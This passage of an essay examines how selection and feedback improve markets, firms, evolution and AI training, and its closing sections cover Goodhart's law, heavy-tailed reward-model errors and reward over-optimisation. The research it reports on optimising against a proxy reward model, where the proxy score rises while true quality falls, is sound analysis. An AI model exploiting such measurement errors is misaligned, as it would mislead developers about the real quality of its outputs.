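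In the first test, 11 buyers and 11 sellers had limits between $0.75 and $3.25. In theory, six units should have sold at $2.00 each. The average price was $1.80 in the first period and $2.03 in the fifth, while the typical distance from $2.00 fell from 11.8% to 3.5%. The right people also traded. Five buyers had limits below $2.00 and should not have bought anything, and only one of them ever did, in the fourth period. Prices moved towards the predicted level in most of the other tests, although no trader knew anyone else's limit. However, Smith kept conditions constant from one period to the next, and they are seldom constant in real markets.

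The traders may not need to be clever. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, describes simulations, run with Dhananjay Gode, in which computer programs traded at random. A selling program picked any price between its cost and $200, and a buying program picked any price between zero and the value of the good to it. These limits kept the programs from trading at a loss. The programs had no memory and did not learn, but they achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, almost the same as human traders. Without the limits, prices were far more erratic. Gode and Sunder concluded that most of the efficiency came from the structure of the auction.

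Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute this. They argue that prices in the random markets never converged, citing a typical spread within a period of 8.53, compared with 1.70 among people and 1.74 for a program with a simple form of learning. They also object that a market cannot stop buyers from paying more than a good is worth to them, because only the buyers know that value. It is the traders who refuse losses, and in the simulations trade was efficient only when they did.

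Both objections are sound, but the efficiency result still holds. If a buyer values a good at $100 and it costs the seller $20, the trade creates a gain of $80 whether the price is $30 or $90. Random traders can therefore capture most of the gains at erratic prices, as long as those with the most to gain tend to trade with each other. The experiments suggest that avoiding losses is enough to make this happen, but that stable prices require some learning.

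Scarf's cycles can also occur when real people trade. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) recreated that economy in a laboratory auction. Average prices circled the equilibrium in the predicted direction when the theory predicted cycles, and converged when it predicted convergence. Production delays can also cause cycles, such as the cobweb cycle discussed in a later section.

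### Alchian, Friedman and Winter

Prices also determine which firms make money, and so which ones stay in business. In 1950, the American economist Armen Alchian argued that this selection can make a market predictable even if no manager knows how to maximise profit. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success", Alchian wrote, in a passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023). In one of Alchian's examples, drivers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the cars will be a day later without knowing anything about the drivers' reasoning.

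Suppose some bakeries happen to use many workers and others use more machinery. If wages rise, the first group is more likely to fail, and the surviving bakeries will use less labour on average, even if no bakery changes its methods. Alchian also expected firms to imitate successful rivals and learn by trial and error, which would speed up the change.

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, made the stronger claim that a firm will prosper if its decisions are close to those that would maximise profit, whatever actually guides them, and will otherwise tend to lose resources. He concluded that economists can treat the surviving firms as if they maximised profit. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists admire Alchian's paper as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists cite it in defence of profit maximisation. Alchian's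 paper supports the evolutionary reading better, since a firm can make a positive profit while falling far short of the maximum.

Friedman's conclusion also depends on prices falling as profitable firms expand. Suppose three bakeries can make a loaf for £1.80, £2.10 and £2.40, and the price is £2.50. All three survive. If the first expands, the extra bread may push the price down to £2.30, and the third starts to lose money. At £2.00, the second does too. Competition has then selected the best of the three methods, but there may be a way to make a loaf for £1.50 that nobody has tried.

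The economist Sidney Winter examined what else the argument requires, in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), and later papers. Four of the difficulties are:

- A firm's way of deciding has to persist. If a bakery sets its prices at random every week, a good week tells us nothing about the next one, and selection has nothing to work on.
- Profitable firms have to grow. If the owner of the cheapest bakery prefers long holidays to a second shop, the price stays at £2.50 and the others survive.
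- A better method may belong to a firm that is too small to benefit from it. A large firm with a worse method can have lower costs because of its size, and drive the small firm out.
- Selection tests a firm's habits only in conditions that have actually occurred.

The last difficulty is the most serious for Friedman, because economists mostly want to predict what firms will do when conditions change. Suppose a bakery always sells 3% fewer loaves when it raises its price by 1%. The most profitable price is then 1.5 times the cost of an extra loaf, and a baker who charges that much out of habit will look like a perfect profit maximiser. When a supermarket opens nearby, a 1% rise begins to reduce the bakery's sales by 5%, and the best price falls to 1.25 times cost. The habitual price is now too high, and the bakery's past survival was no evidence that the habit would suit the new conditions.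 Selection may eventually remove the habit, but until then the prediction that the bakery maximises profit will be wrong.

### Wealth as a measure of belief

Betting markets avoid some of these difficulties because a bettor's winnings automatically increase the size of later bets. If every bettor uses a rule that John Kelly published in 1956, the market learns in a precise sense. In the rule's simplest form, bettors divide all their wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to how likely they think each one is. This maximises the long-run growth of their wealth if their probabilities are right.

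Suppose Ana and Ben bet on a football match. The winning bets share the whole pot in proportion to their size.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth before the match | £60 | £40 |
| Probability given to a home win | 70% | 20% |
| Bet on a home win | £42 | £8 |
| Bet against a home win | £18 | £32 |
| Wealth after a home win | £84 | £16 |
| Wealth after any other result | £36 | £64 |

Half of the pot is on a home win, so the market's probability is 50%. This is also the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth. After a home win, the rule for each bettor is

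new share of wealth = old share × the bettor's probability / the market's probability

which is Bayes' rule, with wealth in place of the probability of a hypothesis. A statistician who gave Ana's view a prior probability of 60% would raise it to 84% after a home win. If the same teams meet again and neither bettor has changed their mind, the market's probability of a home win will be 62%.

Since nobody can own more than 100% of the wealth, the market can't do much worse than its best bettor. If 100 bettors start with equal wealth, the market gives any whole sequence of results at least a hundredth of the probability that the best bettor gives it. Over 1,000 matches, that shortfall averages less than half a percent per match. As in Bayesian updating, though, the market can't give weight to a view that nobody with money holds.

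Wealth may take a long time to move to the most accurate bettors. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and an accurate bettor with 1% of the wealth faces others who all put the chance at 60%. The accurate bettor would need about 225 such bets to hold half of the wealth, so selection hardly matters if the market allows only one a year.

Accurate beliefs don't help someone who bets too much. Suppose a gambler knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time and can bet on it at even odds. Under Kelly's rule, the gambler would risk 20% of their wealth on heads each time. After 60 heads and 40 tails, they would have 7.5 times their original wealth. Someone with the same knowledge who risked half their wealth each time would have about 3% of what they started with.

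Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, survey what happens when traders also decide how much of their wealth to save. The clearest results are for complete markets, in which people can bet on every possible future event. If total wealth stays within bounds, and traders are equally patient and plan as well as they can given their beliefs, those with accurate beliefs eventually hold nearly everything. Their attitude to risk doesn't affect this result, but differences in patience can, because patient people save more. In the example of the event with a 50% chance, a trader who believes the chance is 60% loses about 2% of their wealth per round relative to a trader with accurate beliefs. But if the trader with the wrong belief values next year's spending at 98% of this year's, and the accurate trader values it at 95%, the more patient trader gains about 3% a year from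 saving more. With one such bet a year, the patient trader will eventually hold almost all of the wealth despite having the wrong belief.

In incomplete markets, accurate traders may lose wealth relative to less accurate ones, even when everyone is equally patient. Suppose people can invest only in shares of one farm. Ana judges its prospects correctly and spends 10% of her wealth each year. Ben is too optimistic, so he thinks saving is unusually worthwhile and spends only 5%. They earn the same return, but the ratio of Ben's wealth to Ana's grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90 each year, or about 15-fold over 50 years. In a complete market, Ana could profit from Ben's mistake by overcharging him for a contract that pays out when the harvest is good. If she can trade only shares, she can't bet against his optimism without giving up her own investment.

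### Which firms survive

A firm's profit depends on its prices as well as on how efficiently it produces. Most data sets record only revenue, which combines the two. Suppose two concrete plants use the same inputs. The first makes 110 loads and sells them at £90 each, while the second makes 100 and sells them at £105 each. The first plant is more efficient, but its revenue is £9,900, compared with £10,500 for the second.

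In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson separated price from output using data on American producers of fairly uniform goods, such as ready-mixed concrete, white bread and cardboard boxes. More efficient plants were more likely to survive, but they also tended to charge lower prices, so measures based on revenue understated the effect of efficiency. These measures also made new plants look less efficient than they were, because new plants charged less than established ones. Demand for a plant's products mattered even more for survival than efficiency did. The market was selecting for profitability, and efficiency was only one contributor to it.

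High demand may mean that a plant serves its customers better, or just that it has a good location or customers who have never looked elsewhere. Profit can also leave out costs that other people bear and defects that buyers can't see, which a later section discusses.

Inefficient producers are common, although strong selection for efficiency and effective copying between firms would soon make them rare. Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces almost twice as much from the same measured inputs as one at the 10th. Some of this gap may come from unmeasured differences in skill or quality, and new firms constantly add variation.

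The link between a business's productivity and its growth also seems to have weakened. Ryan Decker and colleagues, in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020), found that differences in productivity shocks between American businesses had grown since the 1980s, but employment responded less to them. In Price's equation, the variance rose while the slope fell, so a wide spread of productivity does not show that selection is working well.

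### Do firms copy themselves?

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, offers a different explanation for the persistent gaps. Firms vary and markets select among them, but firms can't replicate. A bacterium divides into two nearly identical bacteria, whereas a company's spin-off may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful. If firms could copy themselves, Branwen argues, the descendants of one extremely efficient company would by now have taken over whole industries. Branwen adds that a company may not even keep its own qualities as it grows and its staff change.

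The essay goes too far in concluding that firms don't evolve. Price's equation applies even when nothing makes copies of itself. If an efficient bakery grows from 2% of the market to 20% and stays as efficient, the market's average efficiency rises, even though there is still only one such bakery. Parts of firms can also spread separately, as when rivals buy the same oven or copy a recipe. The essay sets aside gains from new technology when it says that the average company is little more efficient than it was 50 years ago, but technology is one of the main things that firms copy.

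The claim that copying is weak has better support. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, follows up on an experiment in India in which consultants taught weaving firms better management practices. Nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had too little time. Many practices had spread to the same firms' other plants, but few had spread to other firms.

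Losing half in nine years means losing about 7% a year, so the industry would improve only if selection favoured better-managed plants by enough to outweigh that loss. Poor copying between firms reduces the gain further. If a company is 30% more productive than average and a spin-off inherits a third of its advantage, the spin-off is 10% more productive than average, and a spin-off from that one is only about 3% more productive. Franchises avoid some of this loss by writing down recipes, kitchen layouts and staff routines in detail, which is easier for a hamburger restaurant than for a research laboratory.

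## How much information one round of feedback carries

The owner of a bakery that goes bankrupt after ten years has made thousands of decisions about staff, rent, recipes and opening hours, and the bankruptcy doesn't show which were mistakes. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many choices caused a good or bad result. How fast a selection loop improves things depends on how well it solves this problem and on how much information each score contains.

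### Credit assignment

One solution is to compare many firms. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* points out that good decisions are on average more common among the survivors, so selection can favour them even if nobody knows why they help. But this is very slow. Suppose that opening on Sundays raises a bakery's chance of survival from 50% to 51%. Among 10,000 bakeries, half of which open on Sundays, luck alone typically makes the survival rates of the two groups differ by about one percentage point. It would take about 90,000 bakeries to reduce the typical difference due to luck to a third of the effect.

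Neural network training usually avoids this problem with backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through every step of the calculation that produced it. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input, 2, by a parameter a = 3, then multiplies the result, 6, by a parameter b = 0.5. The output is 3, but the right answer is 5, so the squared error is 4.

1. Raising the output slightly would reduce the loss by 4 times as much.
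2. Raising b slightly would raise the output by 6 times as much, because b multiplies 6. The slope of the loss with respect to b is therefore −24.
3. Raising a slightly would raise the output by the same amount, because the input doubles the change and b halves it. The slope with respect to a is therefore −4.

Backpropagation uses a single training example to compute a separate correction for each parameter in a neural network. Even with billions of parameters, the backward pass takes only about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

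A program that receives only the final score has to experiment. It could nudge every parameter up or down at random by the same small amount and measure how the score changes. If the score is equally sensitive to each of n parameters, the effect of any one parameter (the signal) is mixed with the combined effect of the other n − 1 (the noise), which is typically √(n − 1) times as large. With 10,001 parameters, the noise is 100 times the signal. Averaging over k trials divides the noise by only √k, so the program needs 10,000 trials just to make the noise as small as the signal.

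Reinforcement learning can combine backpropagation with a single final score. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's explanation of how to train a network to play the video game Pong. The network plays 100 games of 200 decisions each and wins, say, 12. The training program then makes all 2,400 decisions from the won games more likely and all 17,600 from the lost games less likely. Backpropagation computes how to change each parameter to do this, but it doesn't identify which decisions mattered, so a good shot in a lost game is treated as a mistake. The network still improves because, over thousands of games, good shots occur more often in wins. Karpathy's network became slightly better than the game's built-in opponent after roughly 200,000 games.

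According to the same essay, even this limited use of backpropagation needs 3 to 10 times less experience than an evolutionary method that sees only final scores. Learning a model of the environment can save far more experience, because the program can then trace how each action led to the result. One such method learned to balance a pole on a cart in as few as 10 attempts, while standard methods can struggle to do it in 10,000. But this method takes too much computation to use on much harder problems.

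### Measuring feedback in bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning that an event with probability p has happened provides −log₂ p bits, so learning of an event with probability 1/8 provides 3 bits.

Suppose a language model has to fill in a missing word, and gives the right word a probability of p. If the training program shows it the right word, the model receives −log₂ p bits. If the model has to guess, and a verifier only marks the guess right or wrong, the mark provides on average at most the entropy of p:

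H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Probability of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

When p is 0.001, almost every guess fails, and an expected failure provides almost no information.

Seeing the right answer also reveals whether the model's guess would have passed, so on average a pass or fail can't carry more information than the answer. Above p = 0.5, the formulas seem to show the opposite. At p = 0.9, for example, they give 0.47 bits for the mark and only 0.15 for the answer. But the model receives 0.15 bits only if the answer it rated most likely is right. If its probabilities are accurate, another answer will be right 10% of the time, and seeing that answer provides at least 3.3 bits, which brings the average to at least 0.47 bits.

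The gap between the two kinds of feedback is much larger per unit of computation. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or word fragment) of existing text, so every token provides feedback. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens before it receives one mark. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the difference in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

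A token can provide at most about 16 bits, enough to pick one out of the 50,000 to 100,000 in a typical model's vocabulary. Once the model has learned to predict text fairly well, each token provides only about 3 bits. As a check, Ord notes that GPT-4 has room for about 3 bits per token of its training data, assuming a trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens. This is weak support, because the parameters' capacity doesn't show how much useful information they hold.

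Ord assumes that each answer takes more than 10,000 tokens in reinforcement learning on hard maths problems. A pass or fail then provides less than 0.0001 bits per token, at least 30,000 times less than late pre-training does. Ord guesses that an attempt at a long programming task takes a million tokens, which would make the gap a hundred times larger.

These figures are upper limits on the information available, and a model may learn much less. Partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning. Ord acknowledges that bits differ in value. Whether a program works is nearly always worth knowing, which is seldom true of the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

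### Few bits aimed at the task

Reinforcement learning has still made models much better at maths and programming. Ord's best guess is that it teaches a narrow range of skills in depth, while pre-training teaches a very wide range. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at the games they practised, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another.

Another explanation is that a few bits about the task can be more useful than many bits about other things. A worked solution doesn't show which of its details matter, so a model that learns to predict it has to learn them all, including whether the writer began with "First" or "To start". A pass or fail depends only on the result. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that this makes the useful signal easy to separate from the noise. When a model writes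 many answers, whatever helps it succeed is more common in the answers that pass, while irrelevant details are equally common in passing and failing answers and cancel out.

Researchers tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on school maths problems while adjusting only 13 numbers, each of which slightly altered many of the parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, while training on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. With 120 adjustable numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%.

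The 15-point gain may overstate what the model learned. In another table in the paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% on the same test, so learning to present answers in the expected form may account for part of the gain. But reinforcement learning with only 13 trained parameters also raised the average score on six maths tests, most of them harder, from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training every parameter raised it to 55.2%.

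The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Such a small adjustment was enough only because the model could already solve most of the school problems. A network with random parameters would produce any particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, and would learn almost nothing from its failures. Pre-training therefore has to provide most of the knowledge and raise the pass rate before reinforcement learning can do much.

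Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe a case in which demonstrations worked much better than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Their model, which had to diagnose simulated failures in the training of AI systems, scored 0.311 out of 1 at first and 0.785 after training on 1,200 demonstrations. Fifteen steps of GRPO on the original model raised its score only to 0.314. That trial was short, but 60 steps of GRPO after the demonstrations also had no detectable effect on similar problems and added only a third of a percentage point on less familiar ones. The model tended to make the same mistake in every attempt at a problem, so its answers differed too little for GRPO to learn much from them.

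The two explanations are compatible. The number of bits limits how much a model can learn, which is why reinforcement learning needs a strong starting model. The relevance of the bits explains why a strong model can improve quickly. Neither explanation predicts which method will work better on a new task. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists it as an open question when a model needs richer supervision than pass-or-fail rewards.

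### How fast evolution gains information

Natural selection also learns only from outcomes. In 1961, Kimura, in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, asked how fast this process adds information to the genome. Kimura measured information by how unlikely a genome would be to arise by chance. If selection ensures that a particular one of the four DNA letters appears at some position, for example, it has added 2 bits. (This is not the only possible measure. Peck (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, proposes one based on how much organisms reveal about their environments, and vice versa.)

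Kimura found that selection adds genetic information at a rate proportional to the fitness lost in replacing one gene variant with a better one. His estimate of that loss gives about 0.29 bits per generation, or roughly 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, assuming about one generation a year.

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a forum post, gives a simpler version of the argument. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection keeps one child in eight, so it can add at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits per generation. But an addendum reports that a simulated population with sexual reproduction could maintain far more information than expected when mutation was rare. The amount grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple it, whereas the older theory implies it would only double.

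The older limits treat the whole population as if it received one verdict per generation. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a much looser limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C is the paper's measure of the cost of selection, the population average of w log₂ w, where w is relative fitness. If half of the organisms leave no offspring and the others leave twice the average, C is ½ × 2 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The older theory would then allow a gain of 1 bit per generation, but the new limit for a sexual population of 1,000 is 2,000 bits. The inverse-square result from the forum simulation also matches a formula in the paper for large populations under weak selection.

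Selection comes close to the limit only when it is weak. Suppose one organism in an asexual population of 100 has a helpful new gene variant. By chance alone, the variant would have a 1% probability of spreading to everyone. If only that organism reproduces, the variant takes over in a single generation. The gain is log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, but the cost C is also 6.6, so selection has added 1 bit per unit of cost. Very weak selection raises the variant's probability of spreading to everyone only slightly above 1% and adds much less information in total, but it can add as much as 100 bits per unit of cost. Strong selection is inefficient because much of its cost comes from making the variant spread quickly, and the speed has no effect on the final genome.

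Weak selection can maintain a lot of information across many genes, even when it has little effect on any one of them. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 genes, each with a good and a bad version. Each good version raised fitness by 1%. Ns, the population size times this fitness advantage, was therefore 0.4, low enough for drift to largely override selection on any single gene. Yet selection maintained 88 bits of information, which corresponds to about 670 good versions per organism instead of the 500 expected by chance. Maintaining each bit took about a fiftieth as much selection as it does when selection on each gene is strong.

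Barton (2022), in *The “New Synthesis”*, argues that organisms can be well adapted even if drift dominates selection on each of their genes, because small biases across very many genes add up. This argument weakens the conclusion that drift prevents small populations from adapting well.

Recombination lets selection act on genes more independently. Without it, a good gene in a poor genome usually disappears with that genome, and the most successful genome spreads its bad genes along with its good ones. In a sexual population, each gene occurs in many different combinations, so each birth or death can provide separate evidence about it. According to Barton, the rate of information gain is proportional to population size in sexual populations, but only to its logarithm in asexual ones. Increasing the population from a thousand to a million therefore multiplies the rate by 1,000 with sex and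 by only 2 without it. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) notes that Kimura's link between cost and information applies generally to asexual populations but fails with recombination.

The efficient case assumes that the genes' effects roughly add up. If a gene helps only in certain combinations, its average effect is a less reliable guide for selection. Genes close together on a chromosome also tend to be inherited together, which reduces the benefit of sex.

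So actual evolution may be much slower than the new limit allows. For an effective population of 10,000 humans and a cost of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, about 2,000 times Kimura's estimate. A million generations at that rate would specify 10% of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

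### Keeping the evaluator's reasons

People who judge something often know why it is good or bad, but a score leaves out their reasons. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a judge who likes a cake's ganache but wants more cherries, and records only "4/5". The baker then has to find out about the cherries by trial and error. At 3 bits per token, the rate in late pre-training, even a 50-word comment could contain more than a hundred bits.

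Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, describe a method that uses such comments. It improves a piece of text, which may be computer code or the formula of a molecule, in four repeated steps:

1. A language model writes a new version, using the best version so far and all earlier comments.
2. An evaluator compares the new version with the best one, chooses between them and explains why.
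3. The program keeps the winner.
4. It adds the explanation to the record, whichever version won.

The language model's parameters stay the same throughout, and the learning takes place in the text and the record of comments.

In the main test, the method designed molecules to bind to each of six proteins. The score rewarded strong binding, as estimated by a docking program, and resemblance to known kinds of drugs. Stanford AI Lab describes two molecules that scored 5.04 and 4.24. The scores show only that the first is better overall, while the detailed feedback shows that the first binds less strongly than the second because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that helps the second attach to the protein. An obvious next step is to keep the first molecule's core and add an amine.

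The table gives average scores across the six proteins. REINVENT is a reinforcement learning method for designing molecules.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Feedback Descent | 9.91 |
| Best of 260,155 molecules in a database | 9.89 |
| REINVENT | 8.90 |
| Feedback Descent told only which molecule was better | 8.17 |
| Many independent attempts with no feedback | 8.13 |
| Feedback Descent with comments shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

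Feedback Descent beat the best molecule in the database on three of the six proteins. Stanford AI Lab reports that it needed on average 3.8 times fewer runs of the docking program than REINVENT. These results don't isolate the effect of richer feedback, because Feedback Descent also had a language model's knowledge of chemistry and information about known compounds. A fairer comparison is with the version that was told only which molecule was better. That version did hardly better than one with no feedback, so nearly all of the benefit of feedback came from the explanations.

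The explanations have to be accurate, though. Shuffling all of them made the results worse than having none. When Lee and colleagues shuffled only some of them, scores fell on all three proteins they tested. On two of the proteins, shuffling a quarter of the explanations lowered scores more than shuffling half, so the individual results seem to vary a good deal by chance.

The method also improved the instructions given to a language model. With Qwen3-8B, it beat GRPO on all four tasks for the same number of attempts, scoring 60% against 43% on questions that required combining facts from several documents. It did better than GEPA, another method that uses written feedback, on two tasks and worse on the other two.

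Lee and colleagues argue that, under idealised assumptions, methods without directional feedback slow down exponentially as the number of things to adjust grows. But the random nudges described earlier slow down only in proportion to that number, so the size of the advantage depends on the problem and the search method. Written reasons also can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing. The docking program only estimates how well a molecule binds, so a search that finds higher scores more efficiently will also find the program's mistakes more efficiently.

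## Selecting hard on a measure with errors

Almost every measure contains errors, and selection favours candidates whose errors are positive. The harm depends on how common very large errors are, and on whether poor candidates are more likely to have them.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose an employer tests job applicants, and each score is the applicant's true quality plus an independent error. Quality and error both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An applicant who scores +3 is probably both good and lucky. Since quality and error vary equally, each contributes half of the score on average, so the applicant's expected quality is +1.5. When both means are zero, the general formula is

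expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

This effect is called regression to the mean. The fraction works like heritability in the breeder's equation.

The top scorer is still the best choice. An applicant who scores +2 has an expected quality of 1, and the one who scores +3 has a 69% chance of being better. Testing more people also helps, since the best of 100 applicants has an expected quality of about 1.8 and the best of 100,000 has about 3.1. The employer will be disappointed only if they expect the top scorer to be as good as their score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, describes this as the easiest kind of measurement failure to overcome, because Bayes' rule gives the correction.

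The correction can change the decision when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose a second applicant scores only +2, but on a longer test with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected quality is 2/1.25 = 1.6, so they are a slightly better choice than the applicant who scored +3 on the short test.

Selection also makes a test look worse than it is. Among all applicants, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. Among the top 1% of scorers, it is only 0.30, because their scores differ so little. A firm that hires only from this group may find that scores predict performance only weakly and wrongly conclude that the test is useless.

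### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Financial returns are a common example. The table compares a bell-shaped error with a heavy-tailed one, a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom rescaled to have the same variance. Quality follows the same bell curve as before.

| Score | Expected quality, bell-shaped error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
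|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is a bad sign. The most likely explanation for a score of 10 is one enormous error, such as a misplaced decimal point. The top scorer among 100 applicants has an expected quality of about 1.2, but the top scorer among 100,000 has only about 0.1, hardly better than a random choice.

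Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. Let quality V and error X be independent, and suppose the evaluator accepts everyone whose score is at least t. If V has a finite mean, X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the usual one), and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X, then

E(V | V + X ≥ t) → E(V) as t → ∞

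So as the threshold rises, the average quality of those who pass falls back to the average of everyone who applied, because a heavy tail is almost flat far from the centre. To score 100, an applicant of quality 1 needs an error of 99 and an applicant of quality 0 needs an error of 100. With the heavy-tailed error in the table, the larger error is only about 3% less likely, so passing is almost no evidence of quality. With the bell-shaped error, the larger error is about 10⁴³ times less likely. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the tail of X shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit as the threshold rises.

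*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly concludes that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adds an intermediate case for qualities that have a maximum. As scores rise, expected quality approaches the maximum if the error is bell-shaped and returns to the average if the error is heavy-tailed. With Laplace error, whose probability falls by a constant factor for each extra unit, expected quality levels off between the average and the maximum. For example, suppose half of a set of answers are right, right answers get one extra point, and the Laplace error has a scale of 1. Then 73% of answers that score 5 are right, the same share as among answers that score 50.

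### What the errors of reward models look like

These results matter for AI training because developers often select a language model's answers with a reward model, a network that scores answers and is usually trained on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found mostly light tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave 16,000 answers from a language model scores that roughly followed a bell curve, but its results on random text were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but a sample of this size can't rule out rare extremes.

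Light tails are no protection if poor answers have larger errors than good ones. Suppose right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one scores higher 71% of the time. But in a large set, the highest score probably belongs to a wrong answer, because wrong answers vary more. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a rough formula for the number of answers at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one:

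n* = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

Here n* is about 7. If the standard deviation of wrong answers were 1.25 instead of 1.5, n* would be about 3,000, so a test with 100 answers would give no warning.

Gui and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations with bell-shaped errors that were largest for the worst candidates. In one simulation, a longer search gave a worse result than choosing at random. In another, quality fell as the search grew, even though the score ranked about 83% of pairs correctly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption that error is independent of the goal and distinguishes effects of different strengths.

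Gui and colleagues also examined 13 real reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 pairings of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were right at least as often as the average answer. All six exceptions were on the same task, writing short Python programs. With one reward model, InternLM2-7B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 17 percentage points compared with choosing at random.

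Overall accuracy can hide such a defect because a large search depends mostly on the very top scores. The highest-scoring of 64 answers comes from the top 1% almost half the time. In these data, however, ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as a statistic based only on the top scores at predicting where limiting the search would help. The data have only 32 answers per question, so they can't show what would happen in a search through thousands.

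### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures by what causes them:

- **Regression.** The score includes noise, so a selected candidate tends to be worse than the score suggests, like the applicant who scored +3.
- **Extremes.** The measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low at speeds above its design limit, and so stop showing how much damage the wind can do.
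- **Causation.** Someone acts on a correlation, and the action changes it. A company that builds many windmills where a model predicts strong wind may slow the wind enough to make the model wrong.
- **Adversaries.** Other people have their own goals and respond to the measure, as the Hanoi residents who bred rats did.

The first two kinds of failure require only selection. Causal failure requires someone to intervene, but it can happen without any intent to deceive, and even if the original model was perfectly accurate. Only adversarial failure, which a later section covers, involves people working towards a different goal.

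The four kinds often occur together, and heavy-tailed error doesn't fit neatly into any of them. Such error is independent noise, as in regression, but the measure stops working only at extreme scores. The classification is most useful for choosing a remedy, since correcting for noise won't help when the measure has stopped working.

### Over-optimisation curves

To study when further optimisation starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judges with an artificial set-up:

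1. A large reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of the human judges. Its scores counted as the true, or "gold", reward.
2. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. The researchers used these choices to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a language model's answers for the proxy's score, and tracked the gold reward.

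They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers is from the original one. It is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold reward:

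best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

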